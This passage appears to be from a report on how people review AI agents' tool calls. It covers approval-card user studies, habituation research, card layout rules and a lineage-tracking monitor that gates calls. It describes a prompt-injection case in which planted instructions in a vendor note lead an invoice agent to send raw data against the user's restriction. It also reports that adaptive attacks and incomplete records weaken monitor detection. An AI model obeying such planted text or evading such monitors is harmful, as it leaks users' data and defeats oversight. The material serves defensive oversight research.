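The 80 participants were unpaid volunteers from social media communities, 20 for each card. Each practised on two requests and then decided on 12 more, half of them harmful, for 960 decisions in total. The requests came from an agent handling email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing, in tasks of up to 12 steps.

The exact-arguments card showed the short description and the values in the call. The full-log card also showed the user's original restriction and every earlier step in chronological order. The Ledger contained the same facts as the full-log card but arranged them around the consequence of the pending action, so comparing those two cards tests only the effect of the arrangement.

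| Card | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Median decision time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% (66 of 120) | 91.7% (110 of 120) | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% (52 of 120) | 90.0% (108 of 120) | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% (39 of 120) | 87.5% (105 of 120) | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Consent Ledger | 24.2% (29 of 120) | 85.8% (103 of 120) | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

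The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful calls that reviewers approve, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of harmless calls they approve. Both rates are needed to evaluate a card, because reviewers who refused every call would have an unsafe approval rate of zero. The Ledger group approved 37 fewer harmful calls than the short-description group and 7 fewer harmless ones.

Showing exact arguments added only seven seconds to the median decision, and reviewers approved only two fewer harmless calls out of 120. Showing the restriction and log as well added another 15 seconds and accounted for most of the extra workload. At these median times, a hundred approvals would take about 27 minutes with the short description, 39 with exact arguments and 64 with the full log. Few people would accept an hour of reviewing for every hundred calls, so a full log probably suits a small number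 of consequential calls better than routine ones.

Participants also understood more when the cards showed more. They answered 57.1% of comprehension questions correctly with the short description, 67.9% with exact arguments, 76.7% with the full log and 81.7% with the Ledger. Even so, the Ledger group approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests.

### How certain the gain from exact arguments is

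Adding exact arguments to the short description reduced harmful approvals from 66 to 52 out of 120, a drop of 11.7 percentage points. If every decision were independent, the standard error of that difference would be

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 120 + 0.433 × 0.567 / 120) ≈ 0.064.

A simple 95% interval (the estimate ± 1.96 standard errors) runs from about −1 to 24 points. The data are therefore consistent with a card that nearly halves unsafe approvals and with one that makes no difference.

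This interval is too narrow because the 120 decisions came from only 20 people, who each judged six harmful requests. A trusting person is likely to approve more of them than a suspicious one, so six decisions by one person provide less information than six decisions by six people. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions per person and ρ measures how alike one person's decisions are. With m = 6 and an illustrative ρ of 0.2, the variance doubles and the interval widens to about −6 to 29 points.

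The evidence is stronger for the larger step, from the short description to the restriction and full log. Harmful approvals fell by 27 out of 120, or 22.5 percentage points. The simple interval is about 10 to 35 points, and the same illustrative correction widens it to about 5 to 40, still above zero. This is fair evidence that reviewers decide better with the arguments, restriction and history together, but it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the arguments.

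### Harm that the arguments cannot show

Showing exact arguments may have helped only a little here because most of the harmful requests looked harmless even when shown in full. Hossain and colleagues distinguish local violations, which a reviewer can recognise from the call and its arguments, from cumulative violations, which can be recognised only by also looking at earlier steps.

The main example is an agent that reconciles supplier invoices. The user tells it to send the external auditor only summary totals. Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions and copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The user has permitted the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable.

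If the agent had ignored the note and filled `report.csv` with totals, it would still have asked to send a file of the same name to the same auditor with the same tool. A card that lists the exact arguments would look identical in both cases, although one request follows the user's instructions and the other breaks them. A card based only on the arguments can't meet the requirement that different effects produce different cards, because the difference arose when the agent wrote the file.

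A preview of the file might have been enough in this case, since rows of invoices don't look like a short list of totals. A preview would help less if the figures looked permitted but the agent had computed them from data the user wanted excluded, because the reviewer would then have to know where they came from.

In the full-log and Ledger groups, 80 of the 120 harmful requests were cumulative and 40 were local. If the exact-arguments group saw the same mix, as the fixed set of scenarios suggests, its reviewers could have seen the harm in the arguments for only a third of the harmful requests. The 11.7-point drop may therefore understate how much exact arguments help reviewers judge a call like the earlier `delete_records`, where `cascade=true` and `backup=false` are in the call itself.

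Participants also approved some harmful calls when the call and its arguments were enough to recognise the problem. They approved 10 of 40 such local violations with the full log and 7 of 40 with the Ledger.

### How the Ledger arranges the evidence

A full log already shows that raw rows went into the file, but the reviewer has to find that entry, connect it with the attachment, and remember that the user allowed only totals. The Ledger puts these facts together for the reviewer, following four principles.

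The review display quotes the user's original restriction word for word at the top, so that nobody has to judge the request from memory. It then shows the exact action, taking the tool, file and recipient from a separate recorder rather than from the agent's description. If the arguments change after the review, the system checks again.

A log doesn't put together a statement of what a call would do. The invoice card does this directly above the decision buttons. It reads "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", then says that the call would transfer the file to the approved auditor. The card doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the statement with the restriction and decide.

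The fourth principle is to keep every claim checkable. The reviewer can open the two highlighted log entries behind the statement. If the record has a gap, the card shows the gap instead of a guess.

It is still unclear whether this arrangement improves decisions. After adjusting for differences between people, scenarios and tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the Ledger lowered the unsafe approval rate by 7.9 points compared with the full log, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Legitimate approvals also fell by an estimated 1.7 points, with an interval from a 10.9-point reduction to a 7.5-point increase. The evidence for a time saving is slightly stronger, with an estimate of 5.4 seconds per decision and an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds.

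The Ledger seemed most useful when the log was longest. In 12-step tasks, participants approved 13 of 60 harmful requests with the Ledger and 20 of 60 with the log. But when the harm depended on a chain of several intermediate steps, each group approved 7 of 30. A single sentence may compress such a chain too much, and the researchers suggest showing the derivation step by step instead. These sets of requests are small and overlap, so the pattern needs further testing before anyone relies on it.

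The volunteers also knew they were taking part in a study, and half of what they saw was harmful, far more than a reviewer would see at work. The researchers describe their analysis as exploratory and did not register it in advance.

### The monitor behind the consequence statement

A person or program has to determine that `report.csv` contains raw invoice rows. The statements on the card were correct by design in the user study, but in a working product they would come from a monitor that follows data through the agent's steps, which the researchers call lineage tracking.

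The monitor starts with a recorder that captures each call the agent actually issues, with its arguments and effects. When the agent writes a file after reading several inputs, the tracker gives the new file the combined ancestry of all of them. In symbols, if the new file z′ comes from inputs z₁ to zₖ, then

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ),

where L is the set of sources behind an item. This is deliberately cautious, since the agent may have read an input without copying anything from it. A legitimate file of totals also descends from the raw rows, so ancestry alone can't settle the invoice case. The monitor has to consider how the agent derived the file and compare that with what the user allowed.

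Before a consequential call, the monitor predicts the call's effect and returns "unknown" if the record is incomplete, "violation" if the predicted effect breaks the user's restriction, and "allowed" otherwise. Because "unknown" is a separate verdict, missing evidence is not treated as proof of safety.

The same monitor can act as an execution gate, which stops a call without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues tested a strict gate that blocked both violations and unknowns. They ran two small open models as agents, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, each on 120 tasks containing an attack and 120 harmless ones, with and without the gate.

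| Agent | Harmful effects executed, gate off | Harmful effects executed, gate on | Harmless tasks completed, gate off | Harmless tasks completed, gate on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52 of 120 | 6 of 120 | 104 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58 of 120 | 7 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

With the gate off, the system approved every request. The study therefore compares the gate with a reviewer who always clicks "Allow", but a real person would have stopped some of the harmful calls. The 120 attacks came from 24 templates, each run five times, so they are less varied than 120 distinct attacks would be.

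In a separate test of 120 harmful calls, the monitor flagged 107, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. It flagged 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones. On 120 harmless calls, it raised 5 false alerts and returned "unknown" twice. The monitor added a median of 24 milliseconds per check and needed no further calls to a language model.

The monitor caught fewer of the 80 cumulative violations when parts of it were removed. It caught 48 without the links between files and their sources, and 16 without any memory of earlier steps. When it relied on general warnings about sensitive actions instead of comparing the call with the user's restriction, it caught 30, and its false alerts tripled to 15 of 120.

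The results depend heavily on a complete record. When the researchers withheld part of it, the monitor detected only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations, and only 76.7% of harmless tasks finished because the gate blocked unknowns. A host that uses outside MCP servers may well have an incomplete record too, since it sees the calls and replies but not everything a server does. An attack strategy adapted to the monitor also lowered detection, to 60 of 80.

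### Threats missed in a browser game

The volunteers' median decision took between 16 and 39 seconds, depending on the card. A much larger set of decisions comes from a browser game by the developer Alex Wauters, in which players see the full text of a coding agent's command and approve or deny it under time pressure. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays and found that players missed a third of the threats on average.

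| Type of threat | Example | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction | Deleting everything from the top-level folder | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | Adding a scheduled job | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | Contacting an unknown web address | 33.4% |
| Access beyond the task | Reading a file of cloud credentials | 35.0% |

Players recognised commands that destroy things but were three times as likely to miss commands that read secrets. Commands that read secrets warrant more attention, since a leak is usually harder to undo than a deletion.

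Players seem to have reacted more to alarming syntax than to a command's target. They blocked `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time, although it only clears files that the next build will recreate. They blocked a command that set an internal download address 59% of the time, although it was also harmless in the game. A card that explained what `dist/` contains might have prevented many of the `rm` refusals.

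The most-missed threat was `npm run analyze`, which players approved 64.7% of the time. The command runs whatever script the project's files store under the name "analyze", so its text doesn't show what will run. But the game printed the script in the agent's history, just above the prompt, including a step that sent data to an outside address. Players missed 52.5% of threats across three commands of this kind, compared with 28.4% of other threats that sent data out or ran outside code.

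This seems to conflict with the study by Hossain and colleagues, in which the full log helped reviewers, but time probably explains much of the difference. Those reviewers took a median of 38.6 seconds per decision with the log, whereas the players were racing a clock and got through fewer commands if they read slowly. History can help people who have time to read it, but a person in a hurry may look only at the prompt, so the relevant earlier step has to be on the card itself.

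Some players did well only by refusing almost everything. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Another 7% approved every prompt. Wauters also found that misses fell over the first few commands and rose towards the end of a session, though he notes that players may have been rushing before time ran out.

The game can't be used to estimate how often reviewers miss threats in ordinary work. Its players chose to take part and knew they were looking for threats, and about 34% of the commands they saw were harmful. These conditions probably made them more suspicious than usual, while time pressure probably made them more careless. The comparison between types of threat is more useful because players saw every type under the same conditions.

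### Faster checking and false confidence

A consequence statement saves the reviewer work, but a display that makes checking easier can also make people overconfident in the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) studied this with Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. The participants mostly judged finished answers rather than pending calls, so the findings apply only indirectly to approval cards.

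Three studies each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The studies began with the agent's ordinary record of steps, summaries and screenshots, which participants found long and repetitive. In one task, people asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed.

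The next study compared three ways of summarising the record. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the comparison is only rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. An orderly account of the steps had reassured them, but it didn't show whether the agent had carried out each step properly.

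In the last study, the researchers placed the requirements and assumptions beside the full record and linked each item to its evidence. Every participant judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. When they correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one, but the interval for this effect includes zero.

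Accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%, or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. The reported accuracy and confidence averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the two extra correct judgements came from fewer rejections of right answers. Among people who missed an error, average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, though the interval for that increase only just excludes zero.

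One likely cause was the green tick beside each requirement marked complete. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues based the ticks on the agent's own record, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete still got one. A tick is more misleading than a written statement from the agent because it looks like the result of an independent check.

The Ledger takes its facts from a recorder instead and leaves the verdict to the reviewer. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, participants' confidence matched their correctness slightly better with the Ledger than with the log. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.143 with the Ledger and 0.164 with the log (lower is better). But participants saw only correct statements. A deployed monitor would sometimes miss a violation, and the card would have no warning where the reviewer had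 learned to expect one. The researchers call for a study with deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries to measure whether reviewers catch them.

### Habituation

All of these tests were short. People who approve calls every day also face habituation, which means they respond less to something they have seen many times. The strongest field evidence comes from phone permissions. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports a three-week experiment in which students installed and ranked three apps each weekday on their own Android phones.

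Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told participants to refuse any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card, and made them pass a quiz on those four. The 102 people in the analysis saw 7,248 warnings, an average of just under five per person each weekday. About a third of the warnings included a forbidden permission.

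Participants refused 87% of the forbidden apps at the start and 64% after three weeks. The rate fell most, to 55%, among people whose warnings always looked the same. It fell to 76% among people whose warnings changed appearance and were sometimes animated. People were more likely to refuse after a day or more without warnings, but these breaks did not stop the overall decline.

The dangerous permission was on the screen throughout, in plain words that participants had studied. In a survey at the end, they still rated the forbidden permissions 6.0 out of 7 for concern, compared with 2.0 for the harmless ones. They had apparently stopped looking closely or grown tired of finding another app, rather than become less concerned. A reviewer who knows what `backup=false` means could miss it on the fiftieth card for the same reasons.

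Prompts from other software may add to the problem. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments, two of them in the field, in which habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings, even though people can consciously tell the two apart. The effect was smaller when the warnings looked different or people had to respond to them in a different way. Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell's *Trained to accept?* (2010), an experiment with 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, found that people agreed more blindly the more a consent dialog resembled a licence agreement. Reviewers will probably pay less attention to an approval card if it looks like a cookie banner.

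People heed many warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured responses to more than 25 million real browser warnings. Users continued past 9% to 23% of warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites. They continued past 33.0% of warnings about a site's security certificate in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome, so a warning's design and circumstances greatly affect whether people heed it.

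Unlike approval cards, the warnings that people heeded most covered the whole page and were almost never false alarms. An agent may ask about dozens of harmless calls before a dangerous one. Akhawe and Felt also found signs that users pay less attention to warnings they see more often, and that technically skilled users ignore warnings more, which is discouraging for coding agents because their reviewers are mostly programmers.

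Studies of people who review AI agents' work over months are only beginning to appear. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews over about seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that agents submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Written comments fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth.

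Better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments, and Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly. They found that approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall. The agents' changes stayed about the same size. These figures are consistent with both habituation and justified trust in improving agents.

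In interviews and survey responses, practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipped the review when short of time. A product that treats a long run of approvals as a sign of trust, and then offers standing permission, could be basing that permission on fatigue.

Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example showing a command but not its effect on the files. Because the reports cover only cases that ended in damage, they can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

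Showing fewer prompts should slow habituation, but it doesn't guarantee better decisions on those that remain. Kodathala and colleagues explored this trade-off with simulated reviewers and an assumed rate of fatigue. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a professional software background supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The result was less encouraging than the case for fewer prompts suggests.

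One group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The rules cut their prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9, but the group's rate of blocking excessive actions was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who reviewed every action. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt. The groups differed in more than the number of prompts, and the study covered one simulated day, which is too short to measure habituation.

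## Laying out the approval card

Reviewers spend about half a minute on an approval card, which is enough time to read a title, a few values and the buttons. The designer has to make sure that those values include the dangerous ones and that nothing else in the call disappears. The studies compared whole cards and did not measure the effect of any single layout rule, so the support for each rule comes from known display faults.

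### The title

The card's title should name the effect and the target, using values from the call. If the host knows the tool, code can build the title from a template, a fixed sentence with gaps for argument values. A template for `delete_records` might produce "Delete customers?" when `backup` is true and "Delete customers without a backup?" when it is false.

A fixed question can't change in this way. According to Microsoft's documentation on plugins for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the user can see the data Copilot will send, but the plugin's developer writes the question, such as "Do you want to allow searching for budgets?" If the developer doesn't write one, Copilot uses the function's general description. Developers also make mistakes in this text. Microsoft's own sample definition of a tool that creates reminders has a description about creating a budget.

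If the host has no template, the tool's name and its server make a safer title than a guess at the effect. The server matters because a company may have connected both a test database and a live one, each with a tool called `delete_records`. Model Context Protocol guarantees unique tool names only within a server, and its specification advises against using self-reported names to tell servers apart, because two servers can use the same one. The card should instead show the name that the user or an administrator gave the connection, and the account if there are several. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* tells users to review the account as well as the app and the proposed action.

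### The order of the arguments

The card lists destructive arguments first, in an order that the host fixes for each tool. The order in the call has no meaning and can vary between calls. A fixed order helps people who approve the same tool every day find the recipient or the filter. Arguments that are dangerous in combination belong together. For example, `amount` and `currency` can share a line, as in "5,000 JPY", and `recursive` can directly follow `path`.

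Every other argument in the call also needs a place on the card, even if only in a closed section. Before the card appears, a program can list all the arguments, including nested ones, and cross off each one that the card shows, folds away or hides as a secret. Anything left over goes into a plain list at the end, so reviewers can still see an argument that the server added after the card was designed.

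The input for Anthropic's command-line tool can contain a command, a description and a timeout. Anthropic's sample code for approvals prints only the command and description, each under its own label. Omitting the timeout matters little, but a deletion card with the same structure could omit `backup`. For every other tool, the sample prints the entire input, so a new argument would appear without any change to the code.

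### Missing and converted values

An argument that the model leaves out of a call can still affect the result through its default. If `filter` is missing, the card needs a line such as "`filter`: not given, so all rows", which the host can fill in from the defaults recorded beside the marks. If nobody has established the default, the line should read "not given, effect unknown". Only marked arguments need such a line, because listing every harmless default would make the dangerous ones easy to miss.

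Values that the application adds, such as the order number of a refund, belong in the same list. A short note can mark each value as "chosen by the agent", "added by the app" or "tool default". A reviewer who disagrees with a value then knows whether to correct the agent or change a setting.

The host may also convert values before the tool runs, for example by turning text into a number. The UK AI Security Institute's *Tool Approval* says that its testing framework, Inspect, submits native tool calls for approval only after their arguments have passed the tool's schema and been converted to the types the tool expects. Hosts should likewise check and convert arguments before showing the card, so that the reviewer sees what the tool will receive and doesn't have to judge calls that fail the schema check.

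### Long values and invisible characters

The approval card should show a destructive value in full whenever it fits. The earlier filter `inactive = true OR created < '2025-01-01'` has 41 characters and fits on two lines even on a phone. If a value is too long, the card should show its beginning, end and total length, with a way to open the rest. A label such as "First 200 and last 200 of 3,150 characters" makes it clear that most of the text is hidden. A shortened file path should also show both ends. Lists are better shortened by kind than by position, so a card for an email to forty people could give the number of colleagues and list every outside address.

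Some characters are invisible, and others change the direction of text. A file name with a space at the end looks the same as one without, though a computer may treat them as two files. Letters from different alphabets can also look identical, which matters most in email and web addresses. The host can replace invisible characters with a visible tag such as `[zero-width space]` and flag an address that mixes alphabets. It can also replace a long run of blank lines with a count, so that they don't push the rest of the value out of view.

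A card should display argument values as plain text, because rendered headings or links in a value could look like part of the card. Empty text, a missing value and the word "false" in quotation marks can have different effects, so the card should display them differently.

### What may be folded away

The card can collapse unmarked arguments, the middle of a long message, the server's general description of the tool, and the raw call. Each collapsed section should have a label that describes its contents, such as "2 more arguments: `locale`, `page_size`", because a label like "Details" gives the reviewer no reason to click.

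Arguments marked as potentially destructive stay expanded on the card, because reviewers cannot read a collapsed value if the control that opens it fails. Cursor users reported this problem in *Can not see call args in mcp tool calls*. The rule makes cards for unknown servers long, since every argument of an untested tool counts as potentially destructive, but that seems acceptable until someone has tested the tool.

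### The agent's description

The agent's description of the call can help, because a mismatch between it and the call is a useful warning. It needs a label such as "Written by the agent, not checked", and it should come below the arguments so that the reviewer reads the facts first. Anthropic's sample code labels this text "Description", which could just as well mean a description by the tool's developer.

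### Beside the buttons

The line above the buttons is the last thing a person reads before deciding, so it should describe the consequence that is hardest to reverse. The buttons can name the action. "Delete once" and "Don't delete" are harder to press by mistake than "OK" and "Cancel".

If the card also offers a standing permission, its label has to state what the permission covers. The Visual Studio Code manual page *Manage approvals and permissions* describes a dropdown that lets users approve a command prefix such as `npm run build`, which also approves the same command with arguments that no card has shown. For terminal commands, web requests and file access, the editor makes "Allow Once" the default and puts wider permissions in the dropdown.

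ChatGPT's "Allow low-risk actions" button approves the current action as well as later low-risk ones on the same account. Someone could think it only affects later actions and approve the current one without having decided to. Separate controls for the current action and later ones would avoid this confusion.

### Amazon's Cloudscape guidance

Cloudscape Design System's *User authorized actions* (2025), which Amazon last updated in September 2026, is one of the more detailed public guides to approval cards. It recommends matching the effort of approving to the risk. For routine tool calls and commands, the card lets the user choose whether approval applies this time, for this chat or always. For a single consequential action, the user only decides whether to approve it. An irreversible action also needs either a typed confirmation or a warning that lists everything affected.

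Under the guidance, a command shorter than about 40 characters goes in the title, as in "Allow `npm test`?" A longer command appears in full in a code block, under the title "Allow this command?" For a tool call, the title includes only the tool's name. The example card is titled "Allow `list_pull_requests`?" It has a description saying that the tool reads one repository's open pull requests, and it shows the server, tool and arguments as JSON under "Request details".

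| Rule | Tool calls | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| Account for every argument | Met in the example, inside "Request details" | Met, because the whole command appears |
| Put destructive arguments first | Not met, because parameters go into an expandable section | The command keeps its own order |
| Write out defaults that take effect | No guidance | No guidance |
| Show the length and end of shortened values | No guidance | Not needed |
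| Make invisible characters visible | No guidance | No guidance |
| Label the agent's description | No guidance on who wrote the text | No guidance on who wrote the text |

Because of the two columns, a person sees every character of a 200-character command that only reads logs, but has to click to find `backup=false` in a tool call. The 40-character limit works well for saving space in the title, but it is unrelated to how dangerous a command is, since many destructive commands are short.

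The cards for consequential actions are much better. The deployment card has labelled fields for the service, the version and where it will run, and shows that the user can roll back for 24 hours. The deletion card lists three database clusters and shows that their automated backups will also be deleted and that live services still depend on two of the clusters. A `delete_records` card designed this way would show most of what a reviewer needs.

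To use that model, the host has to determine whether an action is irreversible, which for `delete_records` depends on the `backup` argument. The host therefore has to read the marked arguments before choosing the layout, because assigning one kind of card to each tool would give some calls the wrong card.

Requiring reviewers to type `customers` makes them notice the table, but they can type it correctly without looking at `cascade`. Typed confirmation therefore suits rare deletions of one named thing, where the name is the value most likely to be wrong.

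The guidance rightly warns against preselecting or focusing the approve button for risky operations, because a stray press of Enter could confirm them. If nobody responds, the request should expire, and the agent should report that nothing ran.

### Two hosts and the MCP specification

Visual Studio Code's *Use tools with agents* tells users to review a tool's inputs and the command, file or destination it will act on, but doesn't say whether they have to open anything first. An earlier version told users to expand the confirmation dialog to see the input parameters. In sessions with Microsoft's Copilot agent, users can't edit the parameters on general and terminal confirmations, so if a value is wrong, they skip the call and tell the agent what to change.

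OpenAI documents two levels of detail for tool calls in ChatGPT. *ChatGPT Developer mode*, written for people who connect their own MCP servers, explains that users can click a small arrow to see the full JSON input and output of each call. It tells them to review the input of any write action carefully, because a wrong input can destroy, alter or share data. For ordinary connected apps, the approval card describes "the app and the proposed action", but OpenAI does not specify that this includes the arguments, so the people least able to reconstruct a call get the weaker assurance about what they will see.

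The Model Context Protocol recommends showing tool inputs to the user before calling the server, but it does not cover order, shortening or defaults, and it leaves the form of interaction to each product. Both hosts can therefore technically comply. A collapsed section that contains the inputs arguably counts as showing them, and so does a display that appears after the person presses "Allow" but before the host sends the call.

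The Model Context Protocol is much stricter about installing software than about tool calls. When a host offers to set up a local server with one click, it must show a dialog with the exact command, "without truncation", and all its arguments. The danger is that the command runs on the user's own computer. A tool call that contains a shell command can do the same, but only the looser recommendation covers it. A company that builds its own host could reasonably apply the installation requirement to every destructive argument.

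### The `delete_records` card redrawn

The call and its four arguments are the same as in the earlier example. The rows follow the card from top to bottom, and `crm-production` is an invented connection name.

| Part of the card | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Delete old records?" | "Delete customers and linked rows without a backup?" |
| Server | Absent | `crm-production` |
| `table` | "Records" in the title | `customers` |
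| `filter` | "Old" in the title | `inactive = true` |
| `cascade` | Absent | `true`: also deletes rows in other tables that refer to these customers |
| `backup` | Absent | `false`: the tool saves no copy |
| Count | Absent | "4 of 4 arguments shown" |
| Agent's description | Possibly the title, with no label | "Delete old records", labelled "Written by the agent, not checked" |
| Raw call | Absent | In a closed section |
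| Line above the buttons | Absent | "This tool can't restore the deleted rows." |
| Buttons | Two, with no mention of deletion | "Don't delete" and "Delete once" |

The new title includes the two facts that the old card left out, the cascade and the missing backup. It also changes with the call's arguments. With `cascade=false` and `backup=true` it becomes "Delete customers?", and without a filter it becomes "Delete all customers", followed by the rest of the title. The line above the buttons refers only to this tool, because the host can't check whether the company has backups elsewhere. The warning "You can't undo this" might be false, and people who find that out will trust the next warning less.

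If the server has a read-only way to count rows, the host can show on the card how many rows match the filter. More reviewers would probably stop on seeing that the filter selects 1,312 of 1,400 customers than on seeing the word `inactive`. The count may change before the deletion runs, so the card needs to show when it was taken. The host also has to get the count without relying on the agent.

### Showing a call without exposing its secrets

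A card that shows everything can also expose a password. Removing the field is no solution, because the reviewer would not know that the call uses a secret at all. The card can instead give the argument's name, identify the secret and state where it will go, with the value hidden:

`api_key`: billing test key, value hidden, goes to `api.example.com`

A reviewer needs to know whether a key is the test key or the live one and who will receive it, but rarely needs to see its characters. Kitemesh, a smaller agent product, shows the host and path that a call goes to and a redacted form of the arguments.

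The host can identify a secret by comparing the value with those in its store. Ideally, the model never sees the value and passes only a name such as `billing-test`, which the host replaces with the secret when it makes the call. If the host can't identify the value, the card can show "unrecognised secret, 40 characters" with a control to reveal it. Showing the last four characters helps people tell long random keys apart, but it reveals too much of a short password.

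Hiding fields by name alone can hide harmless values and expose secrets. An argument called `token` may only mark a place in a list of search results, while a real password may be part of a web address or an email. The host should hide only the secret itself, so that reviewers can still read the recipients, paths and filters around it.

An outgoing message may do harm by disclosing a secret. Suppose the agent tries to email a supplier and the body contains the customer database password. If the host only replaces the password with dots, the email looks routine to the reviewer. The card should therefore list "contains the customer database password" among the destructive arguments, next to the recipient. Cloudscape recommends keeping a record of each decision in the conversation. That record should keep secrets masked, even if the reviewer revealed them.

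### JSON, a table or a sentence

The redrawn card has around 60 words, perhaps 15 seconds of reading. Raw JSON would be shorter:

`{"table": "customers", "filter": "inactive = true", "cascade": true, "backup": false}`

Raw JSON shows the call completely and exactly, and displaying it takes the developer almost no work. It suits programmers and small calls. MUI, a library of interface components, gives the example of a `delete_files` call with the path `/tmp/data` and `recursive` set to true, which a programmer can understand at a glance. JSON also preserves the structure of nested arguments. But reviewers have to know what an argument like `cascade` means, and JSON writes line breaks as `\n`, so a long email becomes one dense block.

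A labelled table is the best default for people who don't program and for any tool that the team has marked. It can put dangerous arguments first, explain them and show an email body as ordinary text. Deeply nested arguments fit poorly in a table, so they are better shown as indented JSON inside one row.

A sentence such as "Deletes everything in the top-level folder" is best for explaining what a combination of values does, or where there is room for only one line. The host must generate it from its own template and show it with the values. A phone notification has no space for both, so it can announce the request with the sentence alone, but the buttons should appear only after the person opens the card.

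Commands need their own type of card. In DuploCloud's *Tool Approval Types*, a developer chooses between a structured card, which can list each parameter with its type and description, and a terminal-style card, which shows the command as it will run. DuploCloud reasons that the terminal style shows the risk more clearly, since a shell command can do anything its process has access to. For an MCP server, the developer chooses one card type for all its tools, so a server that offers both commands and ordinary functions will show some of them on the wrong card. Even the right card only guarantees that the reviewer sees the whole command, which helps little if they can't tell what it does.

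## Explaining arguments that contain code

Some tools take a whole program as a single argument, such as a terminal tool's `command`, a database tool's `query`, or a Python tool's `code`. With `delete_records`, the host can put `cascade` and `backup` near the top of the approval card and explain each one. If the agent sends the same deletion to `execute_sql`, those choices become a few words inside `query`, or don't appear at all because the database's settings determine them.

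Printing the whole string doesn't solve this, because the effect often depends on things outside the text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which clears out a project's build files and rebuilds it. The instructions for `clean` are in a separate file, the Makefile. A card showing the full command looks the same for both of the paper's example projects, but `clean` deletes only the `build/` folder in one and the source code and project history in the other.

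A host can help reviewers by laying out the syntax, stating in words what is dangerous, showing any script the command refers to, or previewing the result. The later methods in this list reveal more but take more work to build.

### Laying out the syntax

Colour and line breaks show a reviewer where one command ends and the next begins, which matters when a short deletion command follows a long, harmless one. For SQL, the host can put each statement and each condition on its own line. It can also explain unfamiliar options. *ShellVis* (Horowitz and Heer, 2026) mentions explainshell, a tool that breaks a shell command into pieces and shows the documentation for each.

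To colour a command correctly, the host has to split it exactly as the shell will. Shells replace variables, expand wildcards and run commands nested inside other commands, so a simpler parser may colour something as ordinary text when the shell will execute it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) proposes that a program should approve a command automatically only if it reads it exactly as the shell does. Joshi's own agent program, Crewroom, does not yet meet this rule, according to the paper. If a host can't parse a command with confidence, plain text with a note is safer than wrong colours.

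Even perfect highlighting only labels the text already in the argument. It can show the reviewer that `./tool` is a program and `clean` is a build step, but not what either one does.

### Stating the dangerous facts

The next aid is an analyser, a program that reads the command and reports what would matter to a reviewer. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) presents a prototype that looks for six things: connections to other computers, running code fetched from the network, reading passwords or keys, irreversible destruction, gaining higher privileges, and writing outside the project folder. It first strips padding, decodes encoded text and fills in variables where it can. In one example, the agent's description mentions applying editor settings, but the card shown to the reviewer warns that the command runs code from the network. The card also names the address and prints the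 command both as sent and decoded.

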